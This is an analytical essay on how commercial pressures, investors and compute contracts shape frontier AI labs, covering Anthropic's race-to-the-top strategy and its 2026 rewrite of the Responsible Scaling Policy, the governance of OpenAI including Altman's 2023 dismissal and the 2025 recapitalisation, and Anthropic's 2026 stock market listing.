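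### From needing capital to needing revenue

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI (2019) explained that this would cost billions of dollars over the following years for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. OpenAI set up a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, but it did not intend to sell products. It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe artificial general intelligence (AGI).

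OpenAI first argued that it needed capital, and it expected investors to wait for a product that might be many years away. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) described a $1 billion investment from Microsoft as petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need. In a Stanford talk published by STVP (2024), an OpenAI speaker granted that it would in some sense be preferable for OpenAI to be just a nonprofit, but pointed to the cost of data centres. OpenAI (2025) quoted the Charter's line about the cutting edge when it defended its for-profit structure to California's attorney general.

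Anthropic's founders had the same debate. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Bloomberg Businessweek for a 2025 profile of Amodei that some people had wanted a nonprofit, while he and Amodei preferred to keep their options open. By then, investors had put $14 billion into the company. When the writer remarked that Anthropic could no longer ignore commercial incentives after taking so much money, Amodei agreed: "You can't really fight the market head-on." But he said Anthropic could still pull the industry along by example and change what AI companies compete over.

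Given what a frontier lab spends on compute in 2026, its need for revenue is hard to dispute. The claim was weaker in 2023. Anthropic itself pointed out in *Core views* that training the most advanced systems still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, and governments paid for both. A public laboratory could have afforded to train frontier systems then, at least for a while.

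A company can need a lot of revenue without needing every kind. Amodei made a similar point in a Bloomberg interview that TechRadar quotes. He said that a company whose business model conflicts with its values will either betray those values or become irrelevant, so it should choose a business model that fits them. Anthropic, for example, can refuse advertising and still pay for its next AI model.

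### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for the idea that a successful, careful company pushes rivals to adopt its safety practices. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rivals can use the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may match its practices to compete for staff, customers or favourable press. He adds that Anthropic's published risk analyses help the public supervise the whole industry. He does not mean that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

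Anthropic's main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and write that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

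*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) suggests another explanation for the similarity, which is that the labs may have developed their frameworks in parallel under the same regulatory pressure. The dates fit both explanations. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. The design probably came from Anthropic, since its framework was first and others also tied safeguards to levels of capability, but government pressure was probably much of the reason other companies published frameworks, especially the later ones.

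A company can also copy a rival's framework without giving up any revenue. Anthropic reports that some rivals have added filters against biological weapons similar to its own. Those filters are stronger evidence of influence than a copied framework, because they cost money to build and run.

Even if Anthropic deserves all the credit, this success is little evidence that influence requires commercial scale. Anthropic's revenue was only $100 million in 2023, according to Dubach. Its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is about 680 times as much. When OpenAI adopted its own framework, Anthropic had a good model and well-known researchers but hardly any business. Being close to the frontier may therefore give a company influence over its rivals long before it has large sales, and the sales may matter mainly because they pay for staying there.

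Money probably matters more for influence over laws. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* credits Anthropic with helping to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and promises substantial financial backing for further proposals. Legislators also have more reason to believe that companies can operate under a rule if a large, successful company supports it. But these laws mainly make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that discussions of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction in the federal government. Amodei could report some movement by November, because the White House had by then advocated steps similar to the use of outside evaluators, which Anthropic had accepted.

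Dubach proposes comparing how quickly safety practices and capabilities spread through the industry. On the evidence up to May 2026, he thinks capabilities were spreading faster. If he is right, the race to the top was losing to the race for capabilities. That would not refute the idea of a race to the top, since safety practices might have spread even more slowly without Anthropic.

### What Anthropic removed from its own policy

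*Core views* limited the argument for competing. Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards, and the Responsible Scaling Policy put this into practice. As late as May 2025, version 2.2 described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable.

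The policy did sometimes slow Anthropic down. In February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people create biological weapons. Anthropic was then closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the testers offered to work through the night to keep to the schedule, but Amodei told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it after a slight delay that Amodei nonetheless called painful.

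A year later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The table shows the main changes in version 3.0 (February 2026), which Williams and Freund describe in detail.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk acceptable | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
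| Safeguards for future models | Tiers of safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Protection against theft by governments | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do AI research | A documented case that Anthropic had reduced the risks, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A recommendation to the whole industry, at a higher level of capability |
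| Reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use. It promised to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever other companies do, and to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival introduces at a similar cost.

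Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers protection against the most capable state hackers currently impossible. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it into a costly pause.

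The main reason, however, was competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument for scale, which in 2023 was a reason to enter the race with a promise to stop under certain conditions, had by 2026 become a reason to withdraw most of that promise.

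Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before competition forced it to choose. A week earlier, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. From the beginning it had an exception for extreme emergencies, and in the second version Anthropic widened this to cover any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss of the promise than other observers, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. They may be right, but this means they expected a voluntary promise to give up revenue to fail when it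 became expensive.

They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If rivals copied Anthropic's promises, they may also copy its decision to withdraw them. Much of the industry's influence is useful to a careful company only if that company keeps setting a good example.

Anthropic can still choose to hold back. In April 2026 it added that it might pause even where the policy doesn't require it, and in November it delayed training its next model. But it now decides case by case, which leaves more room for commercial pressure than a rule would.

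### Critics of the strategy

The harshest criticism comes from people who share Anthropic's worries about AI. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic has a reputation for care, but if the worst danger comes from the first AI that can rapidly improve itself, and no existing method could control that AI, then the company in the lead would be the most dangerous even if it were also the most careful.

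Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to show that a business can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that Anthropic remains true to this vision. That restates the strategy without answering Adler. Amodei gives a better answer in the November essay. He thinks that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, that the right choices can make it very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

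Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate for what is coming. He argues that by competing, Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices. If even the best practices are not good enough, this is a poor trade. The disagreement depends on how hard it will be to control AI much more capable than people, which evidence about who copied whose framework cannot settle.

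Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. This criticism does not depend on how hard alignment is. Karpf observes that Amodei's proposals would require rivals to do what Anthropic already does, and he expects Anthropic to revise them if they get in its way. Anthropic has already rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives this expectation some support.

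Karpf is also sceptical of outside evaluators with desks at the labs. He argues that if they earn much less than lab staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors only because the government makes them.

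Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June 2026 Amodei had proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can keep an unsafe aircraft out of service. In November he also opposed weakening AI companies' liability for the harm they cause. Such laws would bind Anthropic too, but until they exist, Anthropic decides for itself when safety should cost it money.

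The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Amodei has consulted about his essays, told Bloomberg Businessweek that Anthropic's leaders act in good faith on safety, but that it is hard to be safe while racing. The argument for scale makes this harder because it supports the growth that investors want. Investors rarely need to overrule a chief executive who already believes that growth makes AI safer. The argument may still be true, but the company benefits from believing it, so outsiders should require stronger evidence for it than the company does.

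### How much growth the argument can justify

Most of these objections leave part of the argument intact. A careful company near the frontier can probably do some safety research that it could not do elsewhere, and Anthropic's example has probably had some effect on its rivals. But it does not follow that the company should grow as fast as it can. Amodei himself writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

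An example with invented numbers shows why the footnote matters. Suppose that without a particular careful company, the chance of a disaster would be 20 percent. In second place, the company cuts this chance by 25 percent through its research and example, but raises it by 10 percent by making everyone hurry. The chance is then 20 × 0.75 × 1.10, or 16.5 percent. In first place, the company has more influence and cuts the chance by 30 percent, but the hurry raises it by 25 percent. The chance is then 20 × 0.70 × 1.25, or 17.5 percent. The company lowers the risk in both cases, but lowers it more in second place.

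More generally, a company that cuts the risk by a fraction c does good on balance only if the extra speed raises the risk by less than

c / (1 − c)

For a cut of 30 percent, the limit is about 43 percent. Nobody has measured either effect, so the formula can't show whether Anthropic is above or below the limit. A person who thinks Anthropic should exist can still think it should grow more slowly, and Mowshowitz's point about influence from second place is an argument of this kind.

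The best argument for being first is that a leader has room to slow down. Anthropic has promised to do so in one situation. If it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in dangerous fields, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. So a lead helps only if it is large and the company is willing to lose some of it.

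The same is true of the race to the top, in which Anthropic hopes to show other companies that responsible practices are affordable. It can show this only for practices it keeps. If it gives up a practice whenever the cost becomes serious, its rivals will learn that safety is compatible with commercial success only when it costs little.

The argument is therefore stronger against some kinds of commercial restraint than others. It gives Anthropic no reason to accept advertising, because the lost revenue is too small to affect its place at the frontier. A six-week delay might cost it as much as $4 billion in a quarter, which is a large loss but not obviously enough to end its influence, and if the company survives the delay, others could follow its example. Restricting itself to science without a coding product would leave Anthropic with 1 to 5 percent of its revenue. It could not stay at the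 frontier on that unless someone who did not need the profits paid for its models.

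## How investors and suppliers gain control over decisions

Besides offering a low price for a company's shares, investors who want profits can negotiate rights over its decisions or withhold money until it does what they want. Companies that supply compute can gain influence in similar ways, and some of the largest, including Microsoft and Amazon, are also investors.

### Influence without a lower price

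An investor with enough votes can choose a company's directors, who can replace its chief executive. Investors with smaller stakes usually ask for vetoes over decisions that could cost them their money, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. These vetoes rarely cover which products the company sells. But a lab that needs an investor's consent to issue new shares has a reason to keep that investor happy with its other decisions too.

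An investor can also promise a large sum and pay it in stages. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain commercial milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026). As a hypothetical example, suppose a product that would bring in $1 billion a year would also take a lab past a milestone that releases $5 billion of investment. If the lab refused to sell the product, it would lose the $1 billion a year and put the $5 billion at risk.

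Investors can sometimes influence a company's decisions without a written condition. If the company will run out of money within a year and only a few investors could afford to fund it, those investors can tell its managers what would deter them from investing. Outsiders seldom learn of such conversations, so this kind of pressure is hard to document.

Cloud companies often combine several of these methods. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, studied the investments that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had made in Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff found that the investors had gained consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The labs also had to spend large sums on their investors' cloud services, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs's account of the study. Part of the investment therefore returns to the investor as revenue, and the lab comes to depend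 on one company for both money and computers.

### OpenAI's early funders

By 2017 the founders of OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had concluded that they needed a far bigger computer, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company to pay for it. Elon Musk, OpenAI's first major funder, was open to this but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interest. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, described these talks in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). The founders could not agree, and Musk left the board early in 2018. He also pulled back his financial contributions, chief executive Sam Altman testified (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). OpenAI stayed independent of Musk but had to find someone else to pay for the computer.

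The capped-profit company that OpenAI created in 2019 gave its investors very little formal power. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also warned that, to avoid a dangerous race, it might merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing.

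Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 on these terms. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found that Microsoft's voting rights gave it only the usual protections for a financial investor. The first two agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement did not include that right.

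Microsoft got much more from its commercial contracts. It was OpenAI's only cloud supplier, and it had a licence to all of OpenAI's technology except AGI, which no other outside company could get. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft also gained the right to take part in "major decisions" affecting how OpenAI commercialised the technology, and to place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI. By the autumn of 2023, the nonprofit's board could dismiss anyone at OpenAI, but Microsoft owned the computers OpenAI used and could keep using the existing models if OpenAI collapsed.

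### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors voted to dismiss Altman without first warning Microsoft. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Helen Toner, one of the four, later testified that the cause was a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than any single thing.

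Three days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them all of jobs. The next day, 21 November, the board agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

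The employees had the most direct power over the board, because OpenAI could not build or run its models without them. Microsoft made their threat to leave more believable by giving them somewhere to go together. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that he wanted to "hang on to the band" and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's company xAI (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI had less to offer once Microsoft had hired the two men, though they may have been ready to fund a new company led by them. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that she understood one of these firms had helped draft the employees' letter.

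Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. The Information reported that the sale was back on track once Altman returned, and that it could total as much as $1 billion, or possibly more. If current employees had sold all of that $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, but the true average was probably lower because other shareholders could sell too.

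No one has shown how many employees signed because of the share sale. The signers wrote that the directors lacked competence, judgement and care for the mission. They may also have been loyal to Altman, annoyed that the board had explained so little, or afraid that the company would collapse whatever they did. The number of signatures is not evidence of which reason mattered most.

The directors' change of mind is a little better documented. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the letter and voted for his return. He testified that he was afraid the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". This explains only one director's vote, but it fits the findings of a review by WilmerHale, a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the old board had not expected to destabilise the company.

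Microsoft's influence over the outcome is less certain. The British regulator opened its investigation because it thought Microsoft might have played an important part in Altman's return. Lawyers at the 2026 trial showed the jury text messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed new directors, and Microsoft could briefly send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board. So Microsoft was at least consulted about who would oversee the company afterwards, though it had no say in the dismissal. It is not known whether Nadella's preferences decided any appointment.

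The board was not trying to make OpenAI sell less, so the dismissal was not a test of commercial restraint, though many people remember it as a safety-minded board losing to commercial interests. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The new board had an interest in a calm account of the affair, and Sutskever's memo to the old board complained of an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". But Toner's testimony also points mainly to a loss of trust.

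The case still matters for restraint, because a board that wanted to give up a large product could also face the threat of its employees leaving. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had acted within their powers, but those powers were of little use once the employees were ready to leave and a company with enough computers and money was ready to hire them. A board that had explained a clear safety reason in advance might have kept more of its employees, but it would also have had to persuade them to accept a smaller payout.

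### SoftBank's condition

In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April. It would get another $30 billion in December if it had changed the rules that decide how investors share its profits, but only $10 billion if it had not, according to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). Without this legal change, OpenAI would therefore get $20 billion less, a sum almost six times its 2024 revenue. It could have sought the difference from other investors (Fortune, 2025), but only after publicly failing to meet SoftBank's terms.

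OpenAI was already considering a restructuring before its deal with SoftBank. Delaware's attorney general began examining its plans in October 2024, almost six months before the deal, and OpenAI said publicly that December that it might change its legal form. SoftBank added a deadline and a strong incentive to meet it. Earlier investors may have asked for the change in private, but the public terms of SoftBank's deal don't show whether they did.

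SoftBank's published condition also covered only the division of profits and did not require the nonprofit to give up control. The nonprofit kept control, and SoftBank still paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025 (SoftBank, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). Removing the limit on profits seems to have mattered more to SoftBank than who appointed the directors. Perhaps it did not expect the nonprofit to use its powers in a way that cost investors much.

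### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. After both intervened, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and to keep it under the nonprofit's control.

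Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object. In return, they obtained commitments that the nonprofit would appoint the company's directors, that the directors would consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, and that the nonprofit's safety committee could halt a release. The California Attorney General (2025) also secured 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change in the company's mission, and may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the proposal. This notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the state time to go to court.

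SoftBank's deadline probably helped the attorneys general as well as SoftBank. A long dispute with either attorney general could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, so OpenAI had a strong reason to make concessions. This gave the attorneys general more power to protect the nonprofit's role, but the deadline also left OpenAI little time to consider keeping the old structure.

Microsoft gained from the recapitalisation too. OpenAI removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and extended its rights to cover technology developed after AGI. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft now owns a larger share of the for-profit company than the nonprofit does, and justified this by the risk Microsoft had taken. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, but OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). That is more than six years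 of revenue at OpenAI's rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026. The nonprofit kept its power to block a product, but the company it controls could pay for these services only by selling a great deal.

### Musk's lawsuit and his own company

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to keep it a charity. He asked the court to send $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure. As a former donor, he had no vote and no future funding to withhold, so he could force a change only through a court.

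Musk's case against OpenAI failed in May 2026 because he had brought it too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a nine-person jury took two hours to reach that conclusion, and that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft. Neither decided whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity. Musk announced that he would appeal (*Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, The Decoder, 2026). The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI's stock market listing. It shows that legal challenges should be brought quickly, but gives other nonprofit labs no guidance on how far they may go to attract investors.

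Musk's AI company, xAI, reportedly dropped its status as a public benefit corporation, though Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* still described it as one in October 2025. It has since become part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Even if the reports are right, they would not show that investors demanded the change, because Musk controlled xAI. OpenAI, by contrast, had to negotiate with two state governments for about a year before it could change its structure, because it had a nonprofit parent.

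### Contracts that a lab must pay whatever it sells

A lab with a long compute contract has to pay for the computers even if it decides not to sell the products it meant to run on them. This puts pressure on the lab to bring in revenue, even if the supplier has no veto and doesn't care what the lab sells.

Suppose a lab has $20 billion in cash and $40 billion of revenue in its first year. Salaries and other running costs are $10 billion a year. The lab expects revenue to grow by 30 percent a year, so it has signed compute contracts that cost $30 billion in the first year, $45 billion in the second and $60 billion in the third. The table shows how much cash it would gain or lose each year, in billions of dollars. All the numbers are invented.

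| What happens | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps every product and grows 30% a year | 0 | −3.0 | −2.4 | 14.6 |
| It keeps every product but does not grow | 0 | −15.0 | −30.0 | −25.0 |
| It drops a fifth of its revenue at the start, and the rest grows 30% a year | −8.0 | −13.4 | −15.9 | −17.3 |
| The same, but it can also cancel a fifth of its compute | −2.0 | −4.4 | −3.9 | 9.7 |

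The lab's yearly bills rise from $40 billion to $55 billion to $70 billion. To pay them from sales alone, it would need sales to grow by 37.5 percent in the second year and about 27 percent in the third. If sales grow by 30 percent a year, its savings cover the difference. If it gives up a fifth of its revenue, it runs out of cash in the second year and needs $17.3 billion from investors or lenders by the end of the third. Sales are the same in the last two rows, but the lab can afford to give up the revenue in only one of them because of what its contracts allow.

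The lab might instead rent out the computers it isn't using. If it charged half the price it pays for them, its shortfall after three years would be $3.8 billion instead of $17.3 billion. If it charged the full price, it would be as well off as if it had cancelled. Anthropic had more demand than it had computing capacity to meet in 2026, and could probably have found renters for any spare capacity. In a slump, rents would fall just when investors had become less willing to cover the loss. A contract that hardly limits a lab during a shortage of computing may then force it to sell whatever it can.

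A lab that plans to hold back can sign shorter contracts or pay for the right to cancel. But short contracts can be expensive, as Anthropic found when it rented capacity at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. The lab also risks having too few computers if demand grows faster than expected. Managers who sign for most of their compute years ahead are betting that they won't later want to give up much revenue. Anthropic has made that bet with commitments of nearly $900 billion. One of its suppliers, xAI, is a direct competitor. Smalera reports that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for a data centre until May 2029.

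Large commitments also weaken a company's bargaining position when it has to raise money. In November 2026, potential investors in Anthropic's stock market listing pushed for a valuation below the $1.5 trillion under discussion, according to Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026). People familiar with the talks told Reuters that investors recognised Anthropic's need for capital, given its losses and its commitments to suppliers. Technology shares had also just fallen sharply, so the commitments explain only part of the pressure for a lower valuation. But a company that needs money soon to pay its bills may have to accept terms it could refuse if it had time to wait for a better price.

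### How far this control goes

The British regulator concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, even though Microsoft had about as much influence as an outside investor could have without a seat on the board. Microsoft had what the regulator called "a high level of material influence", but OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. The regulator gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute. In January 2025 Microsoft had given up most of its exclusive right to supply new capacity, and OpenAI was planning data centres with SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment firm MGX. A lab can therefore reduce its dependence on one supplier by finding others, but if it does so by signing more fixed contracts, it may need even more revenue.

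Investors also follow founders. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors tried to restore Sam Altman, the chief executive they had chosen to back, and some were prepared to abandon their existing investment to fund him again. Microsoft wanted to keep the people who had built the technology. If the board had dismissed Altman for wanting to give up a product, the same investors might still have followed him, at least if they believed he would eventually make them money. A founder whom both employees and investors trust may have more room for restraint than one would expect from the contracts.

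Some investors have their own reasons to be careful. A cloud company that sells a lab's models to banks and hospitals would share the embarrassment, and perhaps the legal costs, if those models did serious harm. OpenAI's first investors included a charitable foundation, and all of them agreed in writing that the mission would take priority over their interests. But investors in OpenAI mostly accepted safety powers that others had designed. Nothing in the testimony or the published agreements shows an investor asking OpenAI to give up revenue.

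OpenAI's leaders wanted to grow and needed capital, and investors offered it on terms that made growth harder to give up later. These events therefore do not show that investors forced a reluctant OpenAI to become more commercial. When both sides want the same thing, even someone who has read their full contracts cannot tell who would have won a disagreement.

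## What the stock market did when Anthropic slowed down

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. On 30 November the company announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and its share price rose by almost 16 percent that day. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the shares had already risen by 11 percent in the session before the announcement and investors had several other reasons to buy them.

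### The fall in valuation before the listing

Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September, about two months before Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. Earlier in the year the company was reportedly aiming for a valuation of roughly $2 trillion, according to Technopolis News' *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range* (2026). Reuters reported that by early November the figure under discussion was $1.5 trillion and potential investors were pushing for less.

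Anthropic first proposed an IPO price of $70 to $78 a share. On 18 November it settled on $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, as Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. At the same share count, the proposed range would have valued it at about $1.27 to $1.41 trillion.

These valuations are "fully diluted", meaning they include shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those its employees have yet to earn. Its market value, which counts only existing shares, is about a quarter lower. That is why The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) gives both $1.6 trillion and $1.2 trillion for the company on the same day.

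The expected valuation fell by a quarter or more in the months around the essay. Anthropic had no public share price in September, so nobody can measure how much of the fall the essay caused. Other causes are easier to document. Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed over the summer, and two people told Reuters that investors were waiting for the October figure, which the company had left blank in its filing, to see whether growth had picked up.

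Technology shares were also in their sharpest sell-off in a year. Part of the sell-off followed the elections of 3 November, when voters in many states backed measures to limit data centres. By the day of the listing, traders put the chance of a rise in American interest rates in December at 94 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails to revive AI* (2026). Higher rates reduce what profits far in the future are worth today, and that is when investors expect Anthropic to earn most of its profits.

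The Philadelphia Semiconductor index, which tracks chip companies, lost 11.7 percent in November, according to 钛媒体's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%*. A fall of that size would reduce $2 trillion to about $1.77 trillion, almost exactly Anthropic's fully diluted valuation at the end of its first day of trading. The further drop to $1.5 trillion looks like an ordinary discount, since companies usually sell new shares a little below the price they expect them to trade at. The comparison is rough, because the dates don't match and Anthropic is not a chip company. But the sell-off and the discount could explain the whole fall from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, even if investors didn't mark Anthropic down for the essay.

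Investors who were pushing for a lower price also had a reason to sound doubtful. When Anthropic took orders, demand was strong enough that it raised the price above its range and sold 980 million shares instead of 825 million.

Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than any IPO before it. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy 15 percent more shares, which took the total to $93.5 billion. A private sale of shares at the same time raised about $26 billion more. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) includes the private sale, so it gives a larger figure than most reports of the listing.

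### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

A company selling shares to the public must describe the main risks in a prospectus. In its own, Anthropic warned that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors also have duties to people other than shareholders, and it warned that these duties might conflict with its financial performance and reduce the value of its shares.

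Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, since shareholders cannot easily claim that a company misled them about something it had disclosed. The warnings therefore don't show that Anthropic expected to give up much revenue. But anyone who paid $83 could have read them first. On the day of the listing, Amodei also said that Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development. If buyers took this seriously, they had already allowed for some restraint in the price they were willing to pay. The shares should then fall only if Anthropic held back more than buyers had expected, and could rise if it held back less.

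Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had postponed training a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wanted to copy the model would need them. This may have been the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, or an earlier one. If it was the same delay, the only news on 30 November was that it would last a little longer, that alignment was another reason for it, and that training would start in January at the earliest.

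Before the listing, sceptical investors mostly talked about the price. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the valuation was too high, given how little anyone knew about the size of the market and Anthropic's ability to keep rivals out. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice about buying because shares are often cheaper long after a listing. Neither mentioned safety, though with shares at about 40 times the past year's sales, they had plenty to worry about besides pacing.

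### OpenAI's decision to stay private

OpenAI had announced no plans to list when Anthropic did, though investors were already discussing a possible OpenAI listing in 2027. Altman gave one reason for caution in Abu Dhabi in June 2023, when he said OpenAI would probably make decisions about superintelligence that stock market investors would find very strange. Anthropic also expects to make strange decisions, and has dealt with this by warning shareholders.

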